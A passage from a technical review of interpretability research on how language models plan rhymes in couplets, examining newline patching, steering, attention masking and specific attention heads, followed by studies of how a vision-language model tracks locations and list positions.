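1. Run the original prompt, but give the rhyme word the state it has in the source run. Save what the chosen heads output at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt again with the rhyme word unchanged. At the newline, replace the chosen heads' outputs with the saved ones, then let the model write the line.

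In the second run, source content enters only through the chosen heads at the newline. With the top five heads, 57% of lines took the source rhyme, about 90% of the 63% reached by replacing the newline's entire state at the best layer. The other two heads are head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28. Random sets of heads and a control set based on the comma gave 0%, however many heads were in the set. Replacing the outputs of feedforward layers at the newline also gave 0%.

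The contrast with the controls matters more than the exact percentages. The prompts in each pair seem to differ only in the rhyme word, so the first stage should produce nearly the same head outputs as the source run. The rise from 46% to 57% is therefore probably noise, and the interval for the recovered share extends above 100%. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. Ma and Rui take this as a sign that the five heads form a distinct set, but the extra heads could also introduce something that interferes.

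The first stage also lets other components respond to the changed rhyme word, so some information about the rhyme could have reached the heads indirectly, for example through the comma. But the three leading heads give the rhyme word at least 95% of their attention, so most of the information probably came directly from that word.

These heads may write a sound rather than a planned word. They copy from the rhyme word, and steering at the newline works from about the same layers onward, so the model has few layers in between in which to choose a word. Later feedforward layers at the newline could still turn the sound of "fear" into "appear". The experiment can't show whether they do, because any line with the source rhyme counts as a success.

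The edit is a good test of the write edge, from the rhyme word to the newline, but it doesn't isolate a read edge. Every later token can read the changed newline, so the new rhyme could have reached the end of the line by retrieval, by relaying or through the words written in between.

Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model reads the newline when nobody has edited it, and they suggest further interventions on the five heads. But changing what those heads write would test the write edge again, not the read edge, which still needs a test.

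### Steering at the rhyme word and at the newline

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues compared the same two positions in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included base models and versions trained to follow instructions, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" or "-ake", they averaged the model's state over 85 first lines. They multiplied the difference between two rhyme families' averages by 1.5 and added it to the model's state at one token in one layer. They then generated 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines, and repeated this for 20 pairs of rhyme families.

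Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and even there it was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information about the original rhyme passes directly from the rhyme word to later tokens, bypassing the newline.

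This makes the null results for the other models more convincing, because a push of 1.5 times the average difference is stronger than an ordinary change of rhyme would produce. If even that push barely changes a model's rhyme, the newline probably has little influence as long as the rhyme word is readable.

They also found a matching difference in the models' features, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's state into features much as transcoders do. A feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not to the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline after the first line.

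Steering with the Gemma feature could also change the rhyme. After a first line ending in "weep", the researchers steered the model at the newline using the difference between this feature and one for words like "deep". The model then ended the next line with a word that rhymes with "night" in 832 of 1,000 runs.

### The newline in small models

Jacopin first reported an apparent replication of Anthropic's position sweep in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem with its last word missing, ending "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". The intervention suppressed features for words like "about" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last token, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any other token.

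In Gemma, 95 of the 136 combinations of poem and injected rhyme group had their peak at the last token. In Llama, the injected word had a probability of 0.777 in the best-performing case in the main analysis.

The original version of the paper called this last token the "planning site". Jacopin corrected this in the July 2026 revision, which says that the effective position is the final token of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's was the newline, and that the newline is "causally inert" in these small models. This changes what the result means, because the model predicts the missing word at the final token. A feature for "around" can therefore raise that word's probability almost directly, without the model having to carry a plan forward from an earlier position.

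Jacopin tested this explanation in a September 2026 follow-up covering six transcoders and four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Random features used in place of the chosen one also usually had their largest effect on their own words when injected at the final token. In Gemma and Llama, these effects were hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the chosen feature's. The location of the peak therefore shows where an injection most affects the output, which need not be where the model chooses its rhyme.

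When a prompt ends just before the rhyme, the model also has no line left to plan. The follow-up therefore included prompts that ended at the newline, so the model had to write the entire last line. Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word when suppression and injection were both applied at the newline. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

This line starts with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose only from 21 to 38 out of 720, and even that increase is misleading because it includes lines that both begin and end with "around". After excluding lines that contained the injected word anywhere, Jacopin counted 20 lines ending in that rhyme group without steering and none with it. The same intervention had a nearly maximal effect on the next word, so weak steering doesn't explain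 its failure to change the rhyme.

All of these tests would miss a plan that the transcoder doesn't capture. So Jacopin also replaced the newline's whole state in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the state from a source poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. With the patch, 11 of 1,260 new lines used the source poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of about 1.4%. The patch didn't weaken the original rhyme, which appeared in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it.

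The newline contained some information about the changed word. The cosine similarity between the two newline states, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, was as low as 0.925. With the patch, the new line began with the source poem's rhyme word 33 times instead of 4. So the difference could influence the next word, but it didn't noticeably affect the rhyme.

Gemma 2 2B rhymed in only 28% of the unpatched lines, so a patch couldn't have produced an effect close to the 67% seen in Gemma-3-27B. But if the newline had controlled even a fifth of the rhymes the model did write, about 70 lines would have changed, and only 11 did.

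Jacopin discusses three explanations: the models are too small to plan, the transcoders miss the plan, or the models choose the rhyme only when they write it. The whole-state patch is strong evidence against the second. The third is plausible, but the experiments don't show that the models choose that late. At a token in the middle of the line, a model could attend to the rhyme word and start preparing a particular ending without using the newline.

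### A future animal that a probe can decode

Probes can also decode information that a model does not use when it writes prose. Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes could predict features of a model's answer before the model began writing, and took this as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of those experiments and added a causal test.

They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the stories in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, which usually left at least 600 of 1,000 stories. They then used a small neural network to predict the animal from the state at the last token of the prompt. The network's score, which combined precision and recall and had a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B at every layer except the first, and about 0.6 for Qwen3-8B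 and Qwen3-32B. Scores for the other models were below 0.5.

The causal test paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, then copied the second prompt's last-token state into the first at all layers. If that state held the choice of animal and later tokens relied on it, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in under 10% of cases, and changed to any other animal in under 30%. Qwen3-32B was left out of this test because the software didn't support it.

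Like the patches at the newline, this is a conflict test. The model could still read the original first sentence and work out a suitable animal from it again. The probe may have detected a setting or character that makes a fox more likely, even if the model had not settled on a fox. Hanna and Ameisen add that a plan could be spread over several positions, and that Llama-3-8B responded more to the patch than the Qwen models did. Still, they think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal, such as "a small, curious", were generic enough to introduce almost any animal.

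### Why the models differ

The studies' results agree more than their headline claims do. Ma and Rui found that the newline can redirect the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, as did Maar and colleagues, and neither study found a comparable effect in Qwen3 or Llama. The null result for Gemma 2 2B doesn't contradict the positive one for Gemma 2 9B, since the larger model may have developed a route that the smaller one lacks.

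Model size can't fully explain which models show the effect. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the newline, while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no sign of using it when Ma and Rui patched it. Layer count doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, both more than the 62 in Gemma-3-27B, which does show the effect. Within each Gemma generation, the effect appears only in a larger model, but the size at which it appears differs between generations.

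Differences in how models split text into tokens don't seem to explain why some models use the newline and others don't. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge a comma and newline into one token, which may have a different role from Gemma's separate newline. But the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way as the 27B model and don't use the newline. The example lines that Maar and colleagues print also end without a comma, and steering at the newline still failed in Qwen3 and Llama.

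Some apparent disagreements come from the choice of token and layer. Jacopin found that steering with average differences raised the rhyme rate in Gemma 2 2B but halved it in Llama 3.2 3B, from 60% to 30%. Maar and colleagues reported that they could steer all their models towards a chosen rhyme. But Jacopin steered at the last token of the prompt, four fifths of the way up the network, whereas Maar and colleagues got their most reliable results at the rhyme word in lower layers. By the upper layers, attention heads at later tokens may already have read the rhyme information.

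Whether a patch counts as a success also depends on whether the study counts only lost rhymes or counts new ones. In an early experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin patched the final token of the prompt with a state from another poem. This lowered the score of the model's natural next word by 9.72 logits, a very large drop, but the model never produced the intended rhyme, so the patch would have succeeded only by the first measure.

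Differences in training might explain why Gemma 3 27B uses the newline and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't seem to. Ma and Rui leave that question open. A good way to start on it would be to compare saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, which could show whether the five heads begin copying the rhyme to the newline before later tokens start to depend on it, or whether the two develop together.

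## Which later tokens read the end of the line, and what happens when they are blocked?

Gemma 3 27B still rhymes when the tokens of the second line can't attend to the last word of the first line, or when they can't attend to the newline, but it fails to rhyme when they can attend to neither. Maar and colleagues found this by changing the attention mask so that the chosen tokens received no attention. Among the couplet experiments, this comes closest to a direct test of whether later tokens read the end of the line.

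Only redundant routes would produce this pattern. If the model relied on retrieval alone, relied on recomputation alone, or needed both sources, at least one of the single blocks would have caused a large drop. Maar and colleagues present the result in a bar chart and describe it in words.

Blocking either token alone did little harm, so blocking both must have removed something that both tokens supply. The rhyme is the obvious candidate, but both tokens also help mark the end of a line. The paper reports no control that blocks two unrelated tokens, so the harm could have come from something other than the lost rhyme.

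The newline may normally supply a lot of information, even though the result is still good when it is blocked. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B attends to both tokens while it writes the second line. If one token is masked, a head that reads both can make up for it by reading more from the other.

### Could the newline still read the rhyme word?

The result with the last word blocked depends on which tokens the mask applied to. The mask is described as blocking all information from a masked token to "later positions". Taken literally, these include the newline, so the newline could not have read the last word or copied its rhyme.

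The results make it unlikely that the newline was cut off from the last word. If it had been, blocking that word should have been almost as harmful as blocking both the word and the newline. The rhyme would also have needed another source in the first line, and there are two possible ones. After "sturdy, reddish", the word "brick" is easy to guess, so the state at "reddish" may already favour it. Gemma 3 also splits about a third of the dataset's rhyming words into several tokens, and if the mask covered only the last token, later tokens could still read the earlier pieces.

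However, the second line's tokens could also read those sources during the double block, and the model still rhymed badly. The newline might have been better at extracting the rhyme from them, but a simpler explanation is that it had read the last word before the mask took effect. To test this, one could block only attention to the last word, from both the newline and the later tokens, and check whether the rhyme rate falls.

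If the newline did have access, this experiment shows that its normal state was enough for the model to rhyme well. Patching can't show this because it replaces that state with one from another poem, which redirected up to 63% of lines in the same model. The normal state may still have held only a sound, since any word in the right rhyme family counted as a success.

### Filling in the last word without the first line

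The rhyme rate measures only how the line ends. To find out whether the words before the ending prepare for it, Maar and colleagues used what they call regeneration:

1. Have the model write second lines for first lines from one rhyme family.
2. Remove the first line, and remove the last word of the second.
3. Have the model supply a new last word, and count how often it belongs to the original rhyme family.

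For example, after a first line ending in "brick", the model may write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test then measures how often the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word from the same rhyme family as "trick" when it no longer has anything to rhyme with. The chance level is the average rate at which the model produces words from the other rhyme families.

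In the attention experiment, either the last word or the newline alone was enough for the model to produce a rhyme. But the regeneration score, which reflects how well the words leading up to the rhyme fit it, was highest when nothing was blocked. This suggests that the model normally uses both sources. If it used the newline only when the last word was unavailable, blocking the newline alone should not have affected the score. However, a block could also lower the score by making the line slightly less coherent.

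Shared subject matter could explain part of why all 23 models scored above chance. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and the second line usually stays on the subject. "Night" is then a likely ending even if the model never prepared for a rhyme. The chance level doesn't correct for this, because it comes from the rhyme families of other lines.

When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards a different rhyme family, the regeneration score for the new family was close to the usual score for an unsteered rhyme. Steering reduces the problem because the subject of the first line could not have favoured the new rhyme in the same way. The steering vector could still have favoured it, since the vector is an average difference between two sets of lines and may include differences in mood as well as sound.

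A high score also doesn't show how early the preparation began. In the example, "enduring every" could account for the whole score. So Maar and colleagues also fed the model its own unsteered second lines and compared its predictions at each token with and without steering. In one line from Gemma 3 27B, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely word after "Now" from "it" to "all". But the full probability distribution was still similar at that token, and became clearly different only at a later comma.

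An earlier effect didn't always come with better rhyming. Among couplets that a model rhymed reliably, the position of the first change was largely independent of the other measures. Sometimes the model wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally have ended.

### Two heads that read both tokens

Maar and colleagues steered the newline at layer 27 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and traced much of the effect to two attention heads, head 3 in layer 30 (L30H3) and head 15 in layer 31 (L31H15). They looked for places around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next word, and found that both heads read from the direction that steering had added.

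To measure the importance of the two heads, the team saved the heads' outputs from the steered run. They then ran the model without steering and swapped in only those saved outputs, at the token where the two versions of the line diverge. Each score below is the logit for the first token of the steered ending minus the logit for the first token of the normal ending.

| First line ends in | Normal ending | Steered ending | Score without steering | Score with two heads patched | Score with steering | Effect recovered |
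|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the first three couplets, changing two heads was enough to make the steered continuation more likely than the original. In the fourth, changing two heads recovered two thirds of the effect, but the original continuation was still more likely.

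This is good evidence that later tokens read the newline. The steering vector was added only at the newline, and both runs had the same words until they diverged. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but not to other tokens. Steering the newline cannot change the state of the word before it, so the change in the heads' outputs must have started at the newline. The steering could have changed the values the heads copied or where they attended.

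Most of the effect can also be explained without relaying, because patching the heads at one token recovered most of it, and those heads were not attending to the words in between. Relaying could still account for some of the rest, as could other heads.

Recomputation from the last word alone would not predict any of these results, because steering at the newline could not then affect the later words. Retrieval from the newline alone doesn't fit well either, since the same heads also attend to the last word. The results fit best with redundant routes from both tokens, which may run through the same heads. If Gemma 3 27B has similar heads, that would explain why blocking either token had so little effect in that model, but Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models rely on so few heads.

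The heads seem to pass on a rhyme rather than a finished choice of words. Patching feedforward layers 30 to 39 recovered almost the whole steering effect, and Maar and colleagues conclude that these layers turn the copied information into specific predictions. On this account, the heads at the token before "sun" retrieve something like "-ain" from the end of the first line, and the feedforward layers then use it to predict "sun" as a word that can lead to the rhyme. The model chooses "sun" over "every" before it reaches the rhyme, so this is also evidence of backward planning over a distance of a few words.

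The two heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second line, but they have much effect on the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. An attention map alone would therefore make every word appear to depend on the rhyme.

The experiment covers four couplets, at points chosen because steering had a large effect there. It shows only that the two heads are sufficient to carry a steered signal. Testing whether an ordinary line depends on them would require blocking their attention to the newline without steering. Blocking their attention to the last word, and then to both, would repeat the four conditions on just these heads.

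### A late look back in Qwen3

Qwen3 models seem to fetch the rhyme only as the second line nears its end. Hanna and Ameisen traced how models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed couplets, using up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, they found the same sequence of steps:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Features that mark an approaching line end become active.
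3. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end.
4. The heads bring the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes a rhyming word.

Qwen3-14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, the model attended back to the end of the first. This carried over features for the sound "-ayed", but nothing at that stage specified the word "laid". Qwen3 often represents such a sound with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant.

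Hanna and Ameisen tested the steps by editing the features and the attention. They edited only couplets that the model had originally rhymed, so the starting rhyme rate was 100%. The results below are for models larger than 0.6B.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the line-end features at the end of the first line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| Reverse the approaching-end features during the second line | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
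| Strengthen the approaching-end features early in the second line | The rhyme arrives more than two tokens early |
| Move five heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token | Rhyming is 20–30% higher than when the approaching-end features are reversed, but far below 100% |

The first two edits multiplied the features' activity by −5. The lines stayed fluent, so general damage is unlikely to explain the lost rhymes.

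The last edit blocks attention. To choose the heads, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the approaching-end features and picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. They then left the features unchanged and redirected only those heads' attention to the first token, the usual attention sink. If the 20–30% is in percentage points, fewer than about half of the lines still rhymed.

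All the freed attention weight goes to the first token, so the heads can't compensate by attending more to another copy of the rhyme. The rhymes that survived may have depended on heads outside the chosen five. Reversing the features breaks more rhymes, probably because it affects every head that depends on those features, and it may disrupt other steps too. Hanna and Ameisen don't report making the same edit to five random heads, so it's unclear how much of the drop was specific to the chosen five.

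This result fits both retrieval and recomputation, because the cue and any plan would be at the end of the first line. The experiment is therefore closer to the "block cue" condition than to a test of the newline. It does rule out the possibility that another token stores the rhyme where every later token can read it, because the rhyme rate would then have stayed high.

The timing is more informative, because a plan that guided the whole line would have to reach its early tokens. In the example, the rhyme sound arrived only after the model had written the first half of the line, so it could not have influenced those words by this route. The model then had a few tokens to find a word that had the sound and made sense. This is better described as late retrieval of a rhyme sound than as carrying out a plan for "laid".

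Strengthening the approaching-end features could make the model produce a rhyme early, without the words that would normally lead up to it. Sometimes the model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This also suggests that the rhyme is available whenever the model's state indicates that the line is about to end.

### Did the early words prepare for the rhyme?

The graphs could have missed some early planning. Hanna and Ameisen traced each one back from the rhyming word, taking the rest of the second line as given. If a plan had affected the choice of "flickers" but had no later influence on "laid", the graph for "laid" would not include it.

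Their steering experiments partly fill this gap. After steering towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, they measured how many tokens the new second line shared with the original before the two diverged. Steering made the lines diverge earlier than random sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models. So in the larger models, rhyme features at the end of the first line can affect words well before the rhyme.

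But the changed words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, they led to the new rhyme about as often as the original words did. The 8B and 14B models ended about 40% of steered lines in the new rhyme, compared with roughly 60% of unsteered lines in the original rhyme. The larger models showed a slight trend towards backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the results suggest a lack of strong backward planning.

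This seems to conflict with the regeneration results, since Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in every model, including Qwen3. But the two tests differ in what else the model can read. Regeneration removes the first line, so the score can rise even if the remaining words favour a rhyme only slightly. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which both push strongly towards a particular rhyme and could easily mask such a slight effect. The results are compatible if the words before a rhyme make it somewhat more likely, but the model relies mostly on the end of the first line to choose the ending.

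In a few couplets, the model did prepare for a word a short distance ahead. In some of the 14B model's graphs, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". To test such features, Hanna and Ameisen switched them on while models continued fragments of children's stories. Steering towards "night" changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night", and steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

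These are cases of backward planning, since "in the" and "recurring" set up the word that follows. Such cases were uncommon. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the chosen word, were coherent and had adapted the words before it. The features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. They help produce a phrase of two or three words and are not evidence of a plan that shapes a whole line.

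Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 are therefore more alike than their circuits suggest. Gemma's two heads attend to the first line throughout, while Qwen3's heads start attending to it late, but in both models the rhyme has most of its influence towards the end of the line. The clearest difference is that Gemma 2 9B can also read the rhyme from the newline.

### When attention shifts but nobody blocks it

Jacopin looked for the read edge in Gemma 2 2B by measuring how attention changed when steering replaced the "-out" rhyme with "around". Jacopin compared all 208 heads' attention from the output position to what the paper calls the planning site. These three changed most:

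| Head | Attention before | Attention after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21:H5 | 0.316 | 0.270 | −0.046 |
| L20:H6 | 0.107 | 0.134 | +0.027 |
| L17:H4 | 0.493 | 0.508 | +0.014 |

Jacopin interprets this as some heads dropping the natural rhyme while others pick up the injected one, and says that L21:H5 carries the planning decision to the output. L21:H5 also changed most when Jacopin used a larger transcoder, but by only −0.009. Each figure comes from a single prompt. Injecting "around" without suppressing the "-out" features changed L21:H5's attention by only −0.0035.

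Steering alters the residual stream, which alters queries and keys, so many heads will attend slightly differently. Some of those changes may have no influence on the output, so a change in a head's attention is not enough to show that the head affected the word.

Even if the head does matter, reducing its attention weight from 0.316 to 0.270 has only about 15% of the effect of blocking the edge completely, because a head's output changes in proportion to the weight when the values are held fixed. It is therefore hard to attribute a large change in the model's output to this shift alone.

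Ranking heads by how much their attention changes can also pick out the wrong ones, because it would tend to miss heads that read from the same place whatever the rhyme is. A head can give a token the same weight in both runs and still deliver different content if the token's value vector has changed. L17:H4 gave the site about half of its attention before and after steering, so it could have carried more of the new signal than L21:H5 did.

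A larger shift in attention didn't mean better control of the rhyme. The total shift was larger in Llama 3.2 1B than in Gemma 2 2B for all four prompts compared, yet Llama rhymes unreliably. Jacopin suggests that Llama's signal is spread over too many heads.

It is also unclear which edge the numbers describe. The revised paper places the planning site at the final token of the prompt, position 31 in the main example, but the table of attention changes places it at position 23. If the table uses the same poem, and each word and punctuation mark is one token, position 23 is "about", the word that the last line should rhyme with, and the heads would be reading the cue. In the main example, injecting "around" at any token before the last left its probability near zero, so an edit at "about" could have shifted attention without changing the ending.

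Jacopin also tested whether the model can correct its choice. Injecting a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 did not change L21:H5's attention, which Jacopin takes as a sign that the decision is irrevocable. But layer 21 runs before those layers, so the injection could not have affected the head.

L21:H5 could still be a route for the rhyme. A direct test would be to set its attention to the chosen token to zero in an unsteered run and measure the loss of the natural rhyme. Another would be to keep steering on but hold the head's attention at 0.316. If "around" became as likely as it did when the attention was free to change, then steering would not depend on the shift in attention.

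## What have these tests found in tasks other than rhyme?

The couplet experiments test the read edge only in part. Maar and colleagues blocked it in one Gemma model and traced a steered signal through two heads in another. Gandikota and colleagues did both in a single model, using questions about pictures. In their task, all the text between the stored information and the answer belongs to the prompt, so an edit can't affect the answer by changing the words in between.

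### One question, five possible letters

This is the panel task from earlier, in which Qwen3-VL-8B names the letter inside a given shape, such as the star, in a strip of four panels. The model has 36 layers of 32 heads. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model's next token is the letter. Seven tokens lie between "star" and the colon, mostly markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

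The source run uses the same four shapes in a different order, asks about a different shape and shares no letters with the target run. This is an invented pair:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | star, B | heart, F | circle, M | square, W | star |
| Source | square, C | circle, G | heart, R | star, N | heart |

Without any edit, the target run gives B and the source run gives R. If the target run still gives B after a patch, the copied activation carried nothing that mattered. R means it carried the finished answer, M means it carried a location (panel 3), F means it carried only the request ("heart"), and W means it carried the source's arrangement, in which the star is in panel 4.

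Gandikota and colleagues kept only pairs in which all five letters differed and the model answered both questions correctly. They ranked the model's 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used 100 others to decide how many heads to keep, and tested the chosen heads on 500 more. Testing on separate pairs kept the selection of heads from inflating the results below.

### From the shape word to the colon

When the model processes the word "star", well before it answers, it determines where in the picture to look. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21, which the paper calls binding heads, match the request against the picture. Copying their outputs from the source run made the model answer M in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

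Separate patches show how these heads determine a location. Copying the queries of eight heads at the shape word transferred the request, making the answer F in 81.0% of cases. Having eight heads use the source picture's keys transferred the arrangement, making the answer W in 83.1%. Doing both made it M in 95.0%. But when the binding heads used the source picture's values, the answer stayed at B in 95.4%, so their output seems to encode the answer's location rather than the letter itself. The shape word thus holds information the model has computed from the question and the picture. No couplet experiment has shown the same for the newline.

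At the colon, another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, fetch the location. The paper calls them relay heads, although a head at the colon that reads the shape word directly is retrieving it, not relaying it in the sense used for couplets. The blocking and patching results given earlier are for these 16 heads.

The drop to 7.8% correct when the relay heads couldn't read the text probably overstates what the location alone contributes. A model that had lost only the location should still be right about 25% of the time by guessing among the letters in the four panels. Blocking the heads from reading any text may have removed other information they needed to produce the right letter.

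When only the relay heads read from a run with an edited shape word, 89.0% of answers moved to the new location. This figure may include the effect of more than one edge, because the main text describes the heads as reading the shape word's values, while an appendix refers more generally to the edited run's values. When the heads received the source run's values at the shape word alone, the answer moved in only 47.3% of cases. The question mark alone gave 9.9%, and no other token gave more than 0.2%. The shape word and all the tokens after it together gave 87.5%. The 89.0% therefore probably includes information that the later tokens had copied from the shape word.

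### Two routes for the location

Further blocks confirm that the location takes two routes to the colon:

| Attention blocked | Right answer kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| From the colon to the shape word | 99.7% |
| From the tokens in between to the shape word | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

The colon can get the location directly from the shape word or from the tokens in between, which have already read it. Either route alone is nearly sufficient. With both blocked, the model does no better than guessing among the panels. Stopping all later tokens from reading the word before the shape word left 99.9% of answers intact, so the drop depends on which word is blocked.

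A study that blocked only the colon's attention to the shape word would have found almost no effect. Patching the tokens in between one at a time would also have missed the second route. Replacing the whole state of any one of them never changed the answer, which suggests that the copy spans several tokens.

The knockout alone can't distinguish retrieval from recomputation here, because the shape word both names the shape and holds the location. At the colon, the model might have retrieved only the name "star" and searched the picture again. The patches rule this out as the main explanation. If the relay heads had carried only the name, giving them the source run's values would have produced F, the letter inside the heart in the target run's picture, but it usually produced M.

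### When other tokens have already read the picture

Once the location reaches the colon, 32 heads in layers 19 to 34, which Gandikota and colleagues call gaze heads, use it to read the letter from the picture. Replacing these heads' queries with those from the source run made the model answer M in 74.0% of cases, while replacing the queries of random heads never did. When they changed the location at the shape word but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model answered B in 98.4% of cases, so the new location must have acted through these heads.

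The gaze heads are also nearly sufficient for reading the letter. When only they and the shape word could attend to the picture, the model still answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads.

Yet blocking the gaze heads from the picture left 88.2% of answers correct. To test whether other heads at the colon had taken over, the researchers searched all 1,152 heads again with the gaze heads blocked. The best sets they found moved only 5.6% of answers to the source run's location.

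The backup was at the tokens between the shape word and the colon. They had also read the letter from the picture, so the colon could get the letter from them.

| Blocked from seeing the picture | Right answer kept |
|---|---|
| The 32 gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Every head at the colon | 98.5% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 96.4% |
| The gaze heads and the tokens in between | 2.6% |

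With both routes blocked, the model did no better than chance among the 21 letters used in the task. Blocking every head at the colon did less harm than blocking only the 32 gaze heads. Gandikota and colleagues don't explain why, but when only the gaze heads were blocked, the remaining heads may have brought in other letters from the picture.

This backup holds the finished letter, so it stores more than the shape word does. The gaze heads still seem to have more influence than the backup in an ordinary run. Redirecting their queries changed 74.0% of answers even though the tokens in between could still supply the original letter.

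### Keeping its place in a list

A harder version of the task has six panels, four of which contain the shape named in the question. When asked "What is the letter inside each heart?", the model lists the letters from left to right, separated by commas. At each comma, it has to track how far through the list it is.

Gandikota and colleagues tested what the comma records by copying its state from a source run into the colon of a target run that had not yet written anything. The source run had already given letters from panels 2 and 4. The target run had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, so each kind of record would lead to a different first answer.

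| What the comma might record | Predicted panel | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One letter written | 2 | 92.4–98.4% up to layer 7 |
| Two letters written | 3 | 77.8–90.8% in layers 13–18 |
| Panels 2 and 4 done | 1 | at most 1.2% in layers 20–21 |
| Everything up to panel 4 done | 6 | 98.4% in layer 20, 97.6% in layer 21 |

By layer 20, the comma encodes a position in the picture, which the paper calls a cursor. The cursor marks a panel rather than a letter. When the next heart contained the letter the model had just written, the model wrote that letter again in 95.8% of lists.

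The model sets the cursor by locating the last letter it wrote in the picture, largely with the same binding heads that located the shape. To test this, the researchers let those heads read the keys of a picture in which that letter sat one panel further to the right. The model then skipped that panel in 84.2% of cases, and never did so when the edit was applied to random heads. The same edit at the first of two answers left the next answer unchanged in at least 96.4% of cases.

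In most lists, the model needs the last comma to read the last answer in order to answer correctly. When this was blocked, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of lists and still wrote the right answer in 27.4%. Blocking the comma from reading the colon instead left 99.8% of answers unchanged.

The cursor also affects the order even when nothing inside the model is edited. When the researchers supplied only the letter from the second heart, the model continued with the third in 92.8% of lists and returned to the first in 2.6%. The model chooses the nearest unwritten panel after the cursor, and usually goes back only when none remain to the right.

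### Why the model can't keep handing its place on

Passing a record of progress from answer to answer would use up the model's layers, as Gandikota and colleagues point out. To see how soon, let $\ell_n$ be the layer at which the record is complete after $n$ answers. A later token can use that record only in a higher layer, so

$$\ell_{n+1} \ge \ell_n + 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ell_n \ge \ell_1 + n - 1$$

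In a 36-layer model, such a record could be updated at most 35 times. The practical limit would be much lower, because the cursor first appears in layer 20 and the model chooses the next panel in layers 20 to 25. If the record rose by only one layer with each answer, it would arrive too late for that choice from the seventh answer on.

Writing an answer removes this limit. The letter that the top layer produces becomes a new token, which the model processes from the bottom layer up. The model can then work out its place from the letters already written. If it does so at every answer, the cursor should form at the same depth however many letters it has written. In the two lengths tested this way, one letter and two, the cursor did form at the same depth, in layers 20 and 21.

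The argument allows for a few handovers, and the model does make some. The researchers supplied the second heart's letter followed by the first heart's, then stopped the last comma from reading the second heart's letter. The model repeated that letter in 52.8% of cases. In most of the others, it still moved on to the next heart, so the first heart's letter must have passed on part of the record.

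The model therefore uses both retrieval and recomputation. At the comma, it can retrieve the location already found at the last answer, and it can also read which letter it wrote and search the picture for that letter. The model still continued correctly in 91.4% of cases when the last answer couldn't attend to the picture, and in 98.6% when the comma couldn't. When neither could, it continued correctly in only 18.2% of cases.

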